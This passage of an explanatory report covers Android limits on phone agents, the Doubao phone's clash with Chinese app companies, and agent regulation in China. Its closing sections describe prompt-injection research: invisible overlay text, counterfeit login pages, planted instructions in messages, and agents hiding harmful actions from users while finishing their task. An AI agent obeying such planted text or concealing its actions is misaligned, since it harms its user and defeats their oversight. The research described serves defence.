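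Users can install unregistered apps over a debugging connection without waiting a day. This exception helps programmers, but a trojan already on the phone might also be able to use it to install other unregistered apps. RatHat, for example, can turn on wireless debugging itself.

Verification helps investigators identify who is behind an app and makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, but it does not determine what a registered app may do. A company could verify its identity, register a phone agent and offer it on its own website. If a user then installed the agent, overrode the block on sideloaded apps and turned on its accessibility service, the agent could do what Google bans on Google Play.

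### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Advanced Protection closes this route for people who turn it on. Google introduced this security mode with Android 16 for people who may face targeted attacks, such as journalists and public officials, and for anyone else who wants stronger security. A single switch turns on many protections, including blocking apps from unknown sources and keeping Play Protect running.

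In February 2026, Android Authority found that Google was testing a further restriction in Android's Advanced Protection Mode that would let only accessibility tools use accessibility services (*Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps*, 2026). The site later tried this on a test version of Android 17 with dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in floating pop-ups. Its writers could not give the app accessibility access until they turned Advanced Protection off (*Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*). With the mode on, Android also revokes access from apps that already have it, unless they are accessibility tools.

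The restriction has since reached the finished version of Android. In October 2026, *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*, by Google product manager Lee (2026), listed it among the features available on Android 17 devices. The restriction applies to password managers and automation apps as well as AI assistants, but not to TalkBack and other verified accessibility tools.

Because the mode is optional, it probably doesn't protect many of the people whom banking trojans deceive. Someone who follows a fake antivirus app's instructions to enable its accessibility service is unlikely to have already turned on Android's strictest security setting.

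An update on 1 December 2026 lets users of Advanced Protection choose whether to enable certain protections, including those for USB connections and unsecured Wi-Fi (Keverenge, 2026, *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection*). The accessibility restriction is not among the optional features Keverenge lists, but users can pause the whole mode for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically. Pausing is safer than turning the mode off and forgetting about it, but a scammer who persuades someone to pause it could have three hours to get a malicious app installed.

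### Controls for the developers of target apps

Android also gives some control to the developers of banking apps and other target apps. FLAG_SECURE protects only against screenshots, but another marker, accessibilityDataSensitive, covers the structured list of text and buttons. A developer can attach it to part of a screen, such as an account balance or a payment button, so that services without the accessibility-tool label cannot read or press it. According to Google, developers using Android 16 can protect information such as bank logins with a single line of code. The same feature guards against hidden layers that trick people into tapping the wrong thing, a technique Fratantonio and colleagues used in their experiment.

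Jang and colleagues had proposed a similar marker, but it would also have blocked customers who rely on voice control. The accessibility-tool label solves this problem as long as it is accurate. Google reviews the label for apps on Google Play, but developers write it into the app's files, so a sideloaded trojan could carry a false label.

The marker also lets developers hide content from legitimate agents. The developer decides what counts as sensitive, so a shop that wanted customers to see its advertisements could hide its basket from an independent assistant.

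Developers can also check the phone before showing anything sensitive. Google's Play Integrity service can warn an app that other software, excluding verified accessibility services, may be capturing the screen or controlling the device. A bank's app could then refuse to open its payment page. But the warning shows only that such software is running, so the bank still cannot tell whether a trojan or the customer's own agent is making a payment. According to The Hacker News, apps can also detect when Advanced Protection is on and tighten their own security.

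Some banking apps refused to open if the phone's debugging settings were on, which annoyed programmers who wanted to check their accounts. Kerns (2026), in *Android 17 QPR1 fixes a major headache for enthusiasts*, reports that Google's September 2026 update, released first for its Pixel phones, hides those settings from other companies' apps. The old check was crude and inconvenienced many innocent people, but banks have lost a clue that might have exposed a trojan such as RatHat.

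### Whether the restrictions have reduced abuse

Google reports that in 2025 it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. It also reports that Play Protect blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps from sources such as web browsers and messaging apps. Play Protect blocks these apps because they request permissions that criminals often abuse, so the total may include some legitimate apps. The figures don't measure how much money users would otherwise have lost.

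Google's malware counts cannot show whether the threat is shrinking. Play Protect found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, about twice the 13 million Google reported for 2024. Criminals may have produced more malware, or Google may have become better at finding it. Play Protect's daily scans also rose over the same period, from more than 200 billion to more than 350 billion.

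Singapore provides better evidence because its police count reported crimes. Google first tested its blocking of risky sideloaded apps there, in 2024. That year, the Singapore Police Force recorded a notable fall in malware-enabled scams, even though scam and cybercrime cases overall rose by 10.8 percent. Something specific to malware scams probably caused the fall, but the police attributed it to several causes, so it cannot all be credited to Google's test. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that losses to malware-enabled scams fell significantly again in 2025. This second fall is harder to interpret because total scam losses also fell, by 17.9 percent.

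Research on stalkerware, which people install to spy on a partner or family member, is less encouraging. In *Thwart Me If You Can*, Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) examined 8,428 samples collected up to December 2022 to find out whether changes to Android had limited what this software could do. They found that stalkerware developers had reacted to the changes, but they found little evidence that the apps had lost capabilities. For example, Android 11 narrowed access to phone numbers, yet 136 of the 335 samples built for that version or later could still log calls.

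The study provides little evidence about the newest restrictions. Only eight of its samples targeted Android 13, and it did not cover the stricter accessibility controls that came with Android 14. But its account of how stalkers work is still relevant. A stalker often has the victim's phone in hand and can follow an installation guide and approve every warning, and one who lives with the victim can easily wait out a one-day delay.

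Users can also switch off Play Protect, Google's app scanner. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) examined 20 sideloaded parental-control apps and found that 17 came with instructions to disable Play Protect. In the study's tests, the scanner detected 13 of the 20 apps.

The restrictions have probably prevented some thefts, particularly where Google stopped the malicious app before installation, but they have not ended the abuse. Zimperium's figures show transactions driven by Android malware still rising sharply, long after Google introduced the limits on sideloaded apps.

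The 2026 ban on autonomous use is even less likely to stop criminals, who can hide what their software does or distribute it outside Google Play. RatHat's developers were using an AI model to plan taps through an accessibility service months after the ban took effect. The ban mostly restrains developers who follow Google's rules. Its main safety benefit is that people who get their apps from Google Play are not exposed to those developers' agents, which can make mistakes or follow planted instructions.

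## The Doubao phone and the apps that blocked it

Google Play's rules matter little in China, where the government blocks Google and phone makers run their own app stores. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, made a deal with ZTE, which owns the Nubia phone brand. ZTE gave ByteDance's agent INJECT_EVENTS, the permission to send input to any window, so the agent didn't need an accessibility service. The phone maker had approved the agent, and users approved it whenever they gave it a task, but the companies whose apps it operated had not approved it.

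### The first week

The Nubia M153 went on sale on 1 December 2025 with the Doubao Phone Assistant built in. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and only developers and people in the industry could buy it, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). The first 30,000 sold out in a day, and one reseller asked for 36,000 yuan, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅's article *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026).

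Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes a demonstration video in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurant tables. The assistant could operate Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which compete with ByteDance's own shopping business, as well as the travel app Trip.com.

On 3 December, people who used the assistant to operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, began seeing a warning about an abnormal login environment, and WeChat logged them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank asked customers to disable the assistant before continuing. Users soon reported restrictions in Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings.

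ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat that same evening, according to the technology writer 唐 (2026) in *关于豆包手机二代，我最关心这10个问题*. 杨 (2026) reports in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* that ByteDance withdrew the assistant from financial apps on 6 December. ByteDance's notice described the ban on banking and online payment apps as temporary. ByteDance also restricted the assistant in games with competitive rankings and in collecting points and rewards in apps, which software could otherwise do all day.

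### What the companies admitted and denied

WeChat denied acting deliberately and suggested that the assistant had triggered its existing security controls. This is plausible, since apps cannot easily distinguish legitimate agents from trojans. According to 唐, later technical analyses concluded that WeChat had mistaken the combination of INJECT_EVENTS and screen reading for a cheating script. But WeChat did not say in its reply what had triggered the controls.

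Tencent's co-founder Pony Ma was more hostile in January 2026. He told the company's annual staff meeting that Tencent had always opposed using black-market plug-ins to record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud, which he called "extremely unsafe" and irresponsible, 虎嗅 reports. His remarks suggest that Tencent did not want to adjust its controls to let the assistant through, though they don't prove that it had targeted the phone in December.

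In a statement on 3 December, ByteDance's Doubao team acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission but denied any malicious hacking. The team said the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent and did not make payments or complete identity checks. It also said ByteDance did not store screen content in the cloud or train models on it.

The assistant still sends pictures of the screen to ByteDance's servers. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) cites an industry expert who explains that the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step so that the model can plan the next one, and that the servers do not keep the image. Tencent and ByteDance therefore seem to agree about where the pictures go, but they disagree about whether ByteDance's promise to discard them, which users cannot easily check, is enough to keep users safe.

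A widely shared video increased people's doubts by showing a user's bank balance on other devices logged in to Doubao, so something from the screen must have left the phone. It could have been the text of the assistant's answer, copied across devices as part of a chat, so the video doesn't show that ByteDance was storing screenshots.

ZTE gave ByteDance much deeper access to the phone than Apple gives OpenAI to the iPhone. ZTE's managers compared the phone to an iPhone paired with ChatGPT, according to the AI-generated digest that Caixin published with its article, but the comparison is misleading because ChatGPT on an iPhone cannot open a shopping app and press its buttons.

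### Is the user's consent enough?

ByteDance's defence depends on the user's consent. In the fuller version that Sacks sets out, the data belongs to the device's owner, who has already told the agent what to do with it, so the agent may need no further permission. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an article by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), gives the example of someone who wants a window seat on a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou. If the airline app also had to consent, the passenger could lawfully press the search button but could not lawfully ask an agent to press it. The article adds that an agent's developer would have to negotiate with thousands of app companies, some of them competitors.

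This argument is strongest for tasks that concern only the user, such as finding a flight, and weaker for messaging apps. A WeChat conversation contains other people's messages, and the user cannot consent on their behalf. If the assistant reads a group chat to find out when dinner is, it sends ByteDance screenshots of everyone's messages on that screen.

Banks worried instead about fraud, which was harder to detect because they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, according to Sacks. They already face this problem with trojans such as SharkBot. If customers routinely let software operate their banking apps, signs of automated input would no longer be good evidence of theft.

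It is also unclear who should pay for a mistake. In comments published by Singapore Management University, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham raised concerns about accountability when an agent does something the user has not explicitly approved. Suppose the assistant books a non-refundable room for the wrong week. The hotel app would record an ordinary booking from the customer's account, and the customer could blame ByteDance, ZTE or the hotel app for having a confusing calendar.

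ByteDance reduced these risks by leaving payments and identity checks to the user. But an agent that cannot pay can still expose a balance or pass on a security code, as the assistant did in one of Zou and colleagues' tests. The banks therefore had reasonable grounds to block the assistant entirely. Taobao had a weaker security case for blocking it from searching for shoes, since the user would still have approved the payment.

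### What each side stood to gain

Blocking the agent also protected the app companies' advertising income. Varakantham warned that agents would threaten this income by reducing the time people spend in apps, and thought agents might have to pay for access or share their income to coexist with apps. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that internet companies see user data as their lifeline and are reluctant to give outsiders such powerful access.

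Tencent has a long record of protecting WeChat. In 2017, it reported Huawei to regulators for violating privacy with the Honor Magic, a phone that could suggest restaurants based on users' WeChat conversations. In 2020, Tencent blocked links from Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, again citing privacy, according to Caixin. The privacy objection to the Honor Magic was serious, since the phone was reading private messages, but a link to a competitor's office software seems a smaller threat to privacy.

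ByteDance had as large a commercial stake in the phone as the app companies did. An ordinary app's developer sees only what people do inside that app. 唐 points out that an agent operating the whole phone can observe what someone wanted to buy, which prices they compared and why they gave up, which would be valuable for recommendations and advertising. ByteDance could also earn commission on purchases. It owns the shopping business inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Sacks reports a proposal to use competition law to stop Doubao from steering users there.

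ZTE's share of the smartphone market had fallen to 1.5 percent in 2019, and the deal offered it a chance of revival. ByteDance had approached other phone makers, but most refused to give it the deep access it wanted, according to Caixin's digest. They had their own popular assistants to protect, so they had less reason than ZTE to accept ByteDance's terms. By September 2025, the assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users, while standalone AI apps had 287 million.

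At a forum in Beijing, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had taken a bite out of other companies' cake and might want the whole cake. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that two lawyers at a Fudan University seminar were blunter, arguing that companies blocked agents out of commercial interest and that security was often just the public explanation. These were opinions, not findings about any particular app, but the app companies' later treatment of other agents gives them some support.

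### Consent from both the user and the app

On the day the phone went on sale, an industry body called the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee published security guidelines for agents. The timing suggests that it drafted them before the dispute began. According to 杨, the guidelines established a principle of dual authorisation, under which an agent needs consent from both the user and the target app. The agent must also identify itself and use standard interfaces. Li and colleagues report that it must not bypass an app's checks by simulating a user's behaviour. The Doubao assistant had only the user's consent and worked by simulating a user's taps.

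The same principle would also apply to agents that use accessibility services, because they simulate taps. Honor and other Chinese phone makers had built assistants this way, according to 杨. Sacks describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six phones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users, and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs and operate the screen. Some phones turned the access off after the task, while others left it on after using it to hail a taxi.

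Phone makers control the system software, so they can presumably turn on an accessibility service for their own assistants without asking the user. ByteDance's competitors therefore had not obviously behaved better, and ByteDance was more open about its access because it publicly acknowledged the permission it was using. The experts interviewed for the study wanted a notice before the access begins and a switch that lets users monitor and control it.

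The guidelines are not law, and the committee acknowledged that a robust system of dual authorisation would take time to build. But on 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court gave the principle some force with an interim order, issued the same day it heard what 杨 describes as China's first unfair-competition case involving an AI agent. 杨 interprets the order as judicial recognition of dual authorisation. It binds only the parties while the case continues, so it does not settle what other agents may do. 第一财经 argues that dual authorisation comes from judgments in individual cases, and that China's statutes have always relied on the consent of the person whose data it is.

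### The government's three kinds of decision

Regulators did not intervene immediately. Sacks visited Beijing soon after the launch and heard from people in the industry that officials wanted to see the phone in use before deciding how to intervene.

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, joined the state planning commission and the industry ministry in issuing "implementation opinions" on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of a wider plan to spread AI through the economy. In Sinocism's translation, the opinions treat the safety and reliability of agents as "bottom-line requirements for development", but much of the text is about promoting the industry.

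The part most relevant to phones divides decisions into three kinds. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary on policycn.com, only the user may make some decisions, the agent may make others with the user's authorisation, and it may make the rest by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and to make the final decision, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

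For the grocery order, the agent might search last week's purchases by itself, choose a substitute for the yoghurt if the user had authorised it to, and leave the payment to the user. ByteDance had already set a similar limit by not letting the assistant handle payments or identity checks.

All three categories divide decisions between the user and the agent and give none to the target app, so they do not resolve the dispute between ByteDance and Tencent. The opinions call for faster work on standard interfaces between agents and other software, and for officials to explore a platform for registering agents. Registration could help an app recognise an honest agent, which WeChat could not reliably do in December, but WeChat could still block it.

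The opinions are a policy document. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, says they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and major internet companies, and contain rules for pilots, testing and infrastructure. Wang expects legislation to follow. The opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Finance is not on the list, although banks were among the first companies to object to the Doubao phone.

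### Which rules bind

The payments industry has started writing its own rules. According to 杨, the Payment and Clearing Association of China introduced a voluntary convention known as KYA in August 2026. The name resembles KYC, the "know your customer" checks that banks make before opening an account.

A binding rule may come from a national standard called *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that China's standards authority approved the project in July 2026. The standard will cover agents offered to the public and is meant to turn broad safety principles into requirements that testers can check. It addresses risks including leaked information, uncontrolled permissions and agents that depart from the user's intention. Regulators could use it to decide which products may enter the market.

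In September, China had only a plan to write a mandatory national standard, although 杨 writes that the country went from industry guidelines to such a standard in under a year. The choice of drafters may affect the standard's content. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the work with two public technical bodies, and Sacks describes telecoms companies and private internet companies as rivals in shaping agent standards.

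Another national document, *Technical Requirements for AI Agents*, was ready by December 2026. *中国移动杭州研发中心参编智能体技术要求国家标准，推动智能体产业规范化发展* (肖 and 尚, 2026) reports that the document sets requirements for how agents perceive, reason, act, remember and learn, to give developers and buyers a common basis for comparing them. Its number begins with GB/Z, the prefix for guidance documents, so companies do not have to follow it.

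A requirement that would directly affect phones like ZTE's also appears to be on the way. People's Daily Online reported on 12 November 2026 that agents preinstalled on phones would need certification before they could operate (*AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了*). Certification would add an outside check to a decision that ZTE and ByteDance made between themselves in 2025.

### The second phone

ByteDance and ZTE went through more official procedures before their second attempt. In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration listed the AI model for Nubia's Doubao phone among seven registered AI services that run on phones, according to 凤凰网科技's *努比亚完成智能体大模型备案 二代豆包手机首搭* (2026). On 1 September, the industry ministry licensed the handset for use on phone networks. These approvals cover the AI model and the handset, but they do not give the assistant a right to operate WeChat.

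The Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale as an ordinary retail product on 16 September for 5,999 yuan, or 5,499 yuan after a government subsidy. Planned stock was about 200,000 phones, and one shopping site alone had taken more than 370,000 reservations, according to 深眸财经's *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026). Nubia claimed that the assistant completed more than 80 percent of tasks on the phone.

Two days before the sale, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules that lets developers declare whether the assistant may operate their apps. 伯虎财经's *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026) explains how the assistant is supposed to handle a request:

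1. If the target app's developer has agreed to connect through MCP or A2A, the assistant sends the request directly to the app and does not open its interface. MCP is a standard way for software to offer functions to AI models, and A2A lets one company's agent pass a task to another's.
2. If there is no such connection, the assistant operates the screen within any limits the developer has set. These can cover particular pages, purposes or types of action.
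3. If the developer has refused, the assistant only opens the app, and the user does the rest.

智东西's *5999元，努比亚“二代豆包手机”首发深度体验，Agent Phone成了？* (2026) reports that in its test the new phone's assistant still did most tasks by simulating taps, though some Chinese coverage described the phone as having moved from screen automation to structured integration. The assistant found and booked train tickets in one app and a hotel in another, and left the payments to the user.

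SAEP offers developers seven options, including a complete ban, a ban on screenshots and limits on posting. For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had expressly agreed. After that, ByteDance would treat a developer's silence as permission and gradually open the remaining apps to the assistant based on their level of risk. According to 唐, ByteDance also keeps a log so that developers can trace what the assistant did.

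虎嗅's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), by an internet law commentator, doubts that silence counts as legal consent. In practice, the developer of a small app may never have heard of SAEP and so be unable to refuse it. 杨 also recognizes that if every developer had to opt in, small developers might not spend the money, and agents would work only with the largest apps. ByteDance's default gives users a more capable assistant, but it leaves thousands of other companies to object if they don't want agents operating their apps.

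### The developers who refused

The large companies did object. When the 30 days ended on 14 October, 151 apps were on the refusal list, according to *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* (李, 2026). Tencent and its affiliates had 65 of them, including WeChat and Honor of Kings. Alibaba and its affiliates had another 23, including Taobao and Alipay, which brought the two groups' share to nearly three-fifths of the list. The others included apps from Pinduoduo, the food delivery company Meituan, the social network Xiaohongshu and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China.

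The number rose to 155 by the next day, according to *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* (杨, 2026), and to 166 by 23 October, according to *166款App“婉拒”豆包，智能体赛道走向分层共生* (网易, 2026). Developers can still refuse at any time, and ByteDance has promised to stop operating their apps when they do.

The risk of fraud easily explains why a bank would refuse. The reason the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi refused is less obvious. Both compete with Doubao, and their developers may not want a competitor's agent between them and their users. They may also want to protect users' private chatbot conversations, which can be sensitive.

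The 166 apps are among those that people in China use most, so the count understates how much the assistant lost. 伯虎财经 reports that the new phone could hail a car, book travel and summarise a recorded meeting, but could not like a friend's post on WeChat or order food through Taobao's delivery service, Meituan or JD.com. Price comparison, which had impressed people in the first demonstration, worked only on certain shopping apps. Users joked that the phone was for ByteDance's own services.

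Some owners could not play Honor of Kings even by hand. In September, players reported that the game detected an abnormal device environment on the NaviX Ultra and kicked them out when they logged in or joined a match. ByteDance said that the assistant had not performed any action in Tencent's games, and that it had contacted Tencent but received no clear reply. ByteDance apologised and advised owners to stop trying to log in, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机助手致歉* (2026).

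If ByteDance's account is right, the game's controls locked people out because of what the phone could do, even though the assistant was doing nothing. Tencent has a real interest in stopping automated play, but a refusal under SAEP is supposed to stop only the assistant and leave the owner free to use the app.

### The app companies' own agents

Alibaba and Tencent have meanwhile introduced their own agents, which work with mini-programs and other services inside Alipay and WeChat, where outside businesses sell goods and take bookings without a separate app. 虎嗅's legal commentary compares how these agents and the second Doubao phone obtain consent.

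| | Alipay's Abao | WeChat's Xiaowei | Doubao on the NaviX Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Services inside Alipay | Services inside WeChat | Apps across the phone |
| The developer's consent | Assumed | Required first | Assumed after 30 days unless the developer refuses |
| The user's consent | Switching to the AI version authorises all services; the user can turn them off one by one in the settings | Required, with data sharing between different uses off by default | The user gives the instruction |
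| Sensitive actions | Separate confirmation for payments and medical insurance | No posts to a user's feed or mass messages; a separate card for payments | The user makes the payment |

Alipay's agent, Abao, weakens Alibaba's objection to the Doubao phone. If a business has not built functions for Abao to call, Abao reads the screen of its mini-program and simulates taps. ByteDance's assistant does the same to Alipay, and Alibaba has refused to allow it. 杨 points out that Alipay sets the rules for businesses that have chosen to join its service, while ByteDance applies its rules to companies that never agreed to deal with it. Alibaba therefore can't easily argue that screen automation is too dangerous to use, though it can reasonably object to losing control over who operates its app.

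WeChat's approach is more consistent, because Xiaowei needs the developer's consent before it acts. During 2026, Tencent also opened A2A connections to Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, so their assistants can pass requests to WeChat without reading its screen. This avoids sending screens to the cloud, which Pony Ma objected to, and lets Tencent decide exactly what an assistant can do.

According to 伯虎财经, Nubia and Doubao are not on the list of partners. An A2A connection would not give ByteDance images of WeChat's screen, so the security objection to the first phone does not explain the omission. The more likely explanation is that ByteDance competes with Tencent for users' time and to be the assistant they ask first.

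## Experiments on deceiving phone agents

Registration and certification can show who built a phone agent and how it behaved in testing. They are much weaker evidence of how it will behave when it opens a message from a stranger, because an instruction planted in the message can make even an honest developer's agent act against its user.

### Text that people cannot see

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. These agents run on a computer and operate an Android phone over a debugging connection.

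The researchers assumed that the victim had turned on debugging, which these agents require, and had installed a malicious app. The app could not change Android, the agent or the AI model. Depending on the attack, the app needed permission to draw over other apps, permission to manage shared files, an accessibility service or no permission.

Several of the attacks work because a model can read text on the screen that a person cannot see. The model works from a screenshot, which is a full rectangle and includes the areas hidden by the phone's rounded corners and camera gap. It can also read text that is almost transparent and too faint for a person to make out. Hidden text is harmless on an ordinary phone because nobody reads it, but an agent may mistake it for part of the app it is using.

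Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker can interfere with either the agent's view of the screen or the connection between the phone and the computer. For that connection, the agents rely on debugging and accessibility features that other apps can sometimes exploit. The team built seven attacks and ran each one 20 times per agent.

| Attack | Where it interferes | What the malicious app needed | Result |
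|---|---|---|---|
| Almost invisible text over another app | Screen | Permission to draw over other apps | Six AI models each read it in at least 18 of 20 trials |
| Text in areas hidden by the casing | Screen | Permission to draw over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Counterfeit login page | Screen | Accessibility service | All five agents entered the login details in every trial |
| Altered screenshot | Connection | Access to shared files | Worked on four agents in 19 or 20 of 20 trials |
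| Intercepting text on its way to the phone | Connection | No permission | Worked on three agents in every trial |
| Recording text as the agent enters it | Connection | Accessibility service | Worked on all five agents in every trial |
| Running a command on the user's computer | Connection | Depends on how the attacker plants the text | Worked on four agents in every trial |

In the trials with hidden text and altered screenshots, the researchers counted a success when the model read the planted words or recognised a planted image, even if the agent did not then obey an instruction. These results are less alarming than they look, because a model must read an instruction for the attack to work but may then ignore it.

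The researchers also demonstrated one complete attack. A user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message, and text planted by a malicious app changed what the agent typed. Because AppAgent handled that text unsafely, the user's computer ran part of it as a command. The malicious app needed only permission to draw over other apps and manage shared files, yet the attack spread from the phone to the computer. The demonstration shows that the separate weaknesses can be combined, but it does not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

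Developers can fix some of these weaknesses themselves. MobA avoided the altered screenshots by sending each picture straight to the computer, and Open-AutoGLM's text encoding stopped the command attack. The counterfeit login page is harder to counter because a picture of a window doesn't prove which app drew it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents check which app is in the foreground, but say that Android gives outside agents no trustworthy mark of a genuine system dialog.

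The study did not cover preinstalled agents, but Zou and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on one, the Doubao assistant. Their malicious app, which could draw over other apps and use an accessibility service, waited until the assistant opened Gmail on its hidden display. It then showed a false notice there about a slow network, with a refresh button. The assistant pressed the button, which the attacker could have linked to a different action, such as confirming a subscription. The notice appeared only on the hidden display, so the user could not have noticed it by watching the phone.

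### Attacks in ordinary messages

An attacker without an app on the victim's phone can still attack the agent by writing something it will read. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MobileWorldSafety* by giving six agents 142 tasks across 13 Android apps and planting instructions in emails, text messages, web pages, social media posts, stored files and replies from outside tools. The user's request was always harmless, and the attacker controlled only the planted content.

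When the agents reached this content, they carried out at least part of the attacker's instruction in 40.4 to 66.9 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for operating screens, had the lowest. But MAI-UI-8B failed to reach the planted content in 53 of the 142 tasks. The researchers left those tasks out of its rate, but they still think its low score partly reflects a lack of skill, which may hinder it on the attacker's task as well as the user's.

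The simplest defence is to warn the model. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to treat content from apps as untrusted, the rate at which it was deceived fell from 57.9 to 41.5 percent. However, the number of tasks in which it resisted the attack but failed to do what the user wanted rose from 5 to 19. Users might switch the warning off if their agent keeps failing to finish tasks.

All six agents were least likely to follow instructions that arrived in a tool's reply. This is modest evidence for structured integration. Structured integration would not remove the risk, though, because a supermarket's function could still return a product review that a stranger wrote.

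*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks tailored to the agent. Some of its 83 test cases used planted messages or posts, and others used a false dialog inside an unofficial copy of an app. Attacks adapted from existing tests succeeded against an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.8 percent of cases. The researchers' program observed the agent's route through the task, planted an attack at a vulnerable point, and revised it over as many as 15 attempts. It succeeded in 85.1 percent of cases.

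Someone who posts a malicious review cannot watch a stranger's agent at work, so 85.1 percent is far above the risk an ordinary user faces from a single post. But an attacker could buy the same phone and rehearse on it. A certifier who ran only the older attacks would have concluded that this agent was fairly safe. Jin and colleagues also found that when a human expert chose in advance where to plant an attack, the Gemini agent never encountered it in 13.3 percent of cases, which a careless tester could record as successful defences.

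### The public competition

In the largest of these experiments, people invented the attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition with $40,000 in prizes that the security company Gray Swan organised with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not target a particular company.

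The scenarios involved using software tools, writing code and operating web pages through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Operating web pages is the closest of these to using a phone, although none of those scenarios used phone apps. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it.

In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a sensible summary of the other emails and misses the deadline.

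Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When these two models operated web pages, the rates rose to 1.1 and 16.2 percent. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and it could have arisen by chance.

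These rates probably overstate the danger of any single attack outside the competition. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they needed to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess much of this. But a low rate can still mean many victims. If a million people's agents read the same planted review and one in 200 followed its instructions, the attack would succeed against 5,000 people.

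Attackers can also reuse many attacks across models. The researchers took the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44 to 81 percent worked, depending on the model. One group of almost identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A phone maker that switched to another company's model would therefore still be exposed to some of the same attacks.

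The results matter especially for user oversight because the attacks had to be concealed. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a study of four models, found that an attack's visibility depends on whether the agent then returns to the user's task. For example, a shopping agent might send the user's address to a stranger and then finish the grocery order. The user would see the right groceries and have little reason to read a log of every tap. The study covered single requests, and its authors acknowledge that users might notice an attack later in a longer conversation.

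### Results for newer models

AI companies have made models considerably harder to deceive since the competition. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's clearest improvement over Opus 4.8 is in resisting prompt injection, including when it operates computers and browsers. According to The Decoder, none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5. In a separate Gray Swan test that allowed the attacker 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0 percent against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

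OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-Red's attacks came directly through the chat. The average failure rate was 3.77 percent when the malicious instructions were in content that an agent processed. A phone agent is exposed to this second kind of attack whenever it opens a message or a web page.

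Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks beat that model 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. An email filter might stop someone from sending a hundred suspicious messages to one person, but it would not stop them from posting a hundred product reviews.

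Results also vary with the type of task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts to deceive it in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. A model's resistance to deception in coding is therefore weak evidence that it can safely operate a phone.

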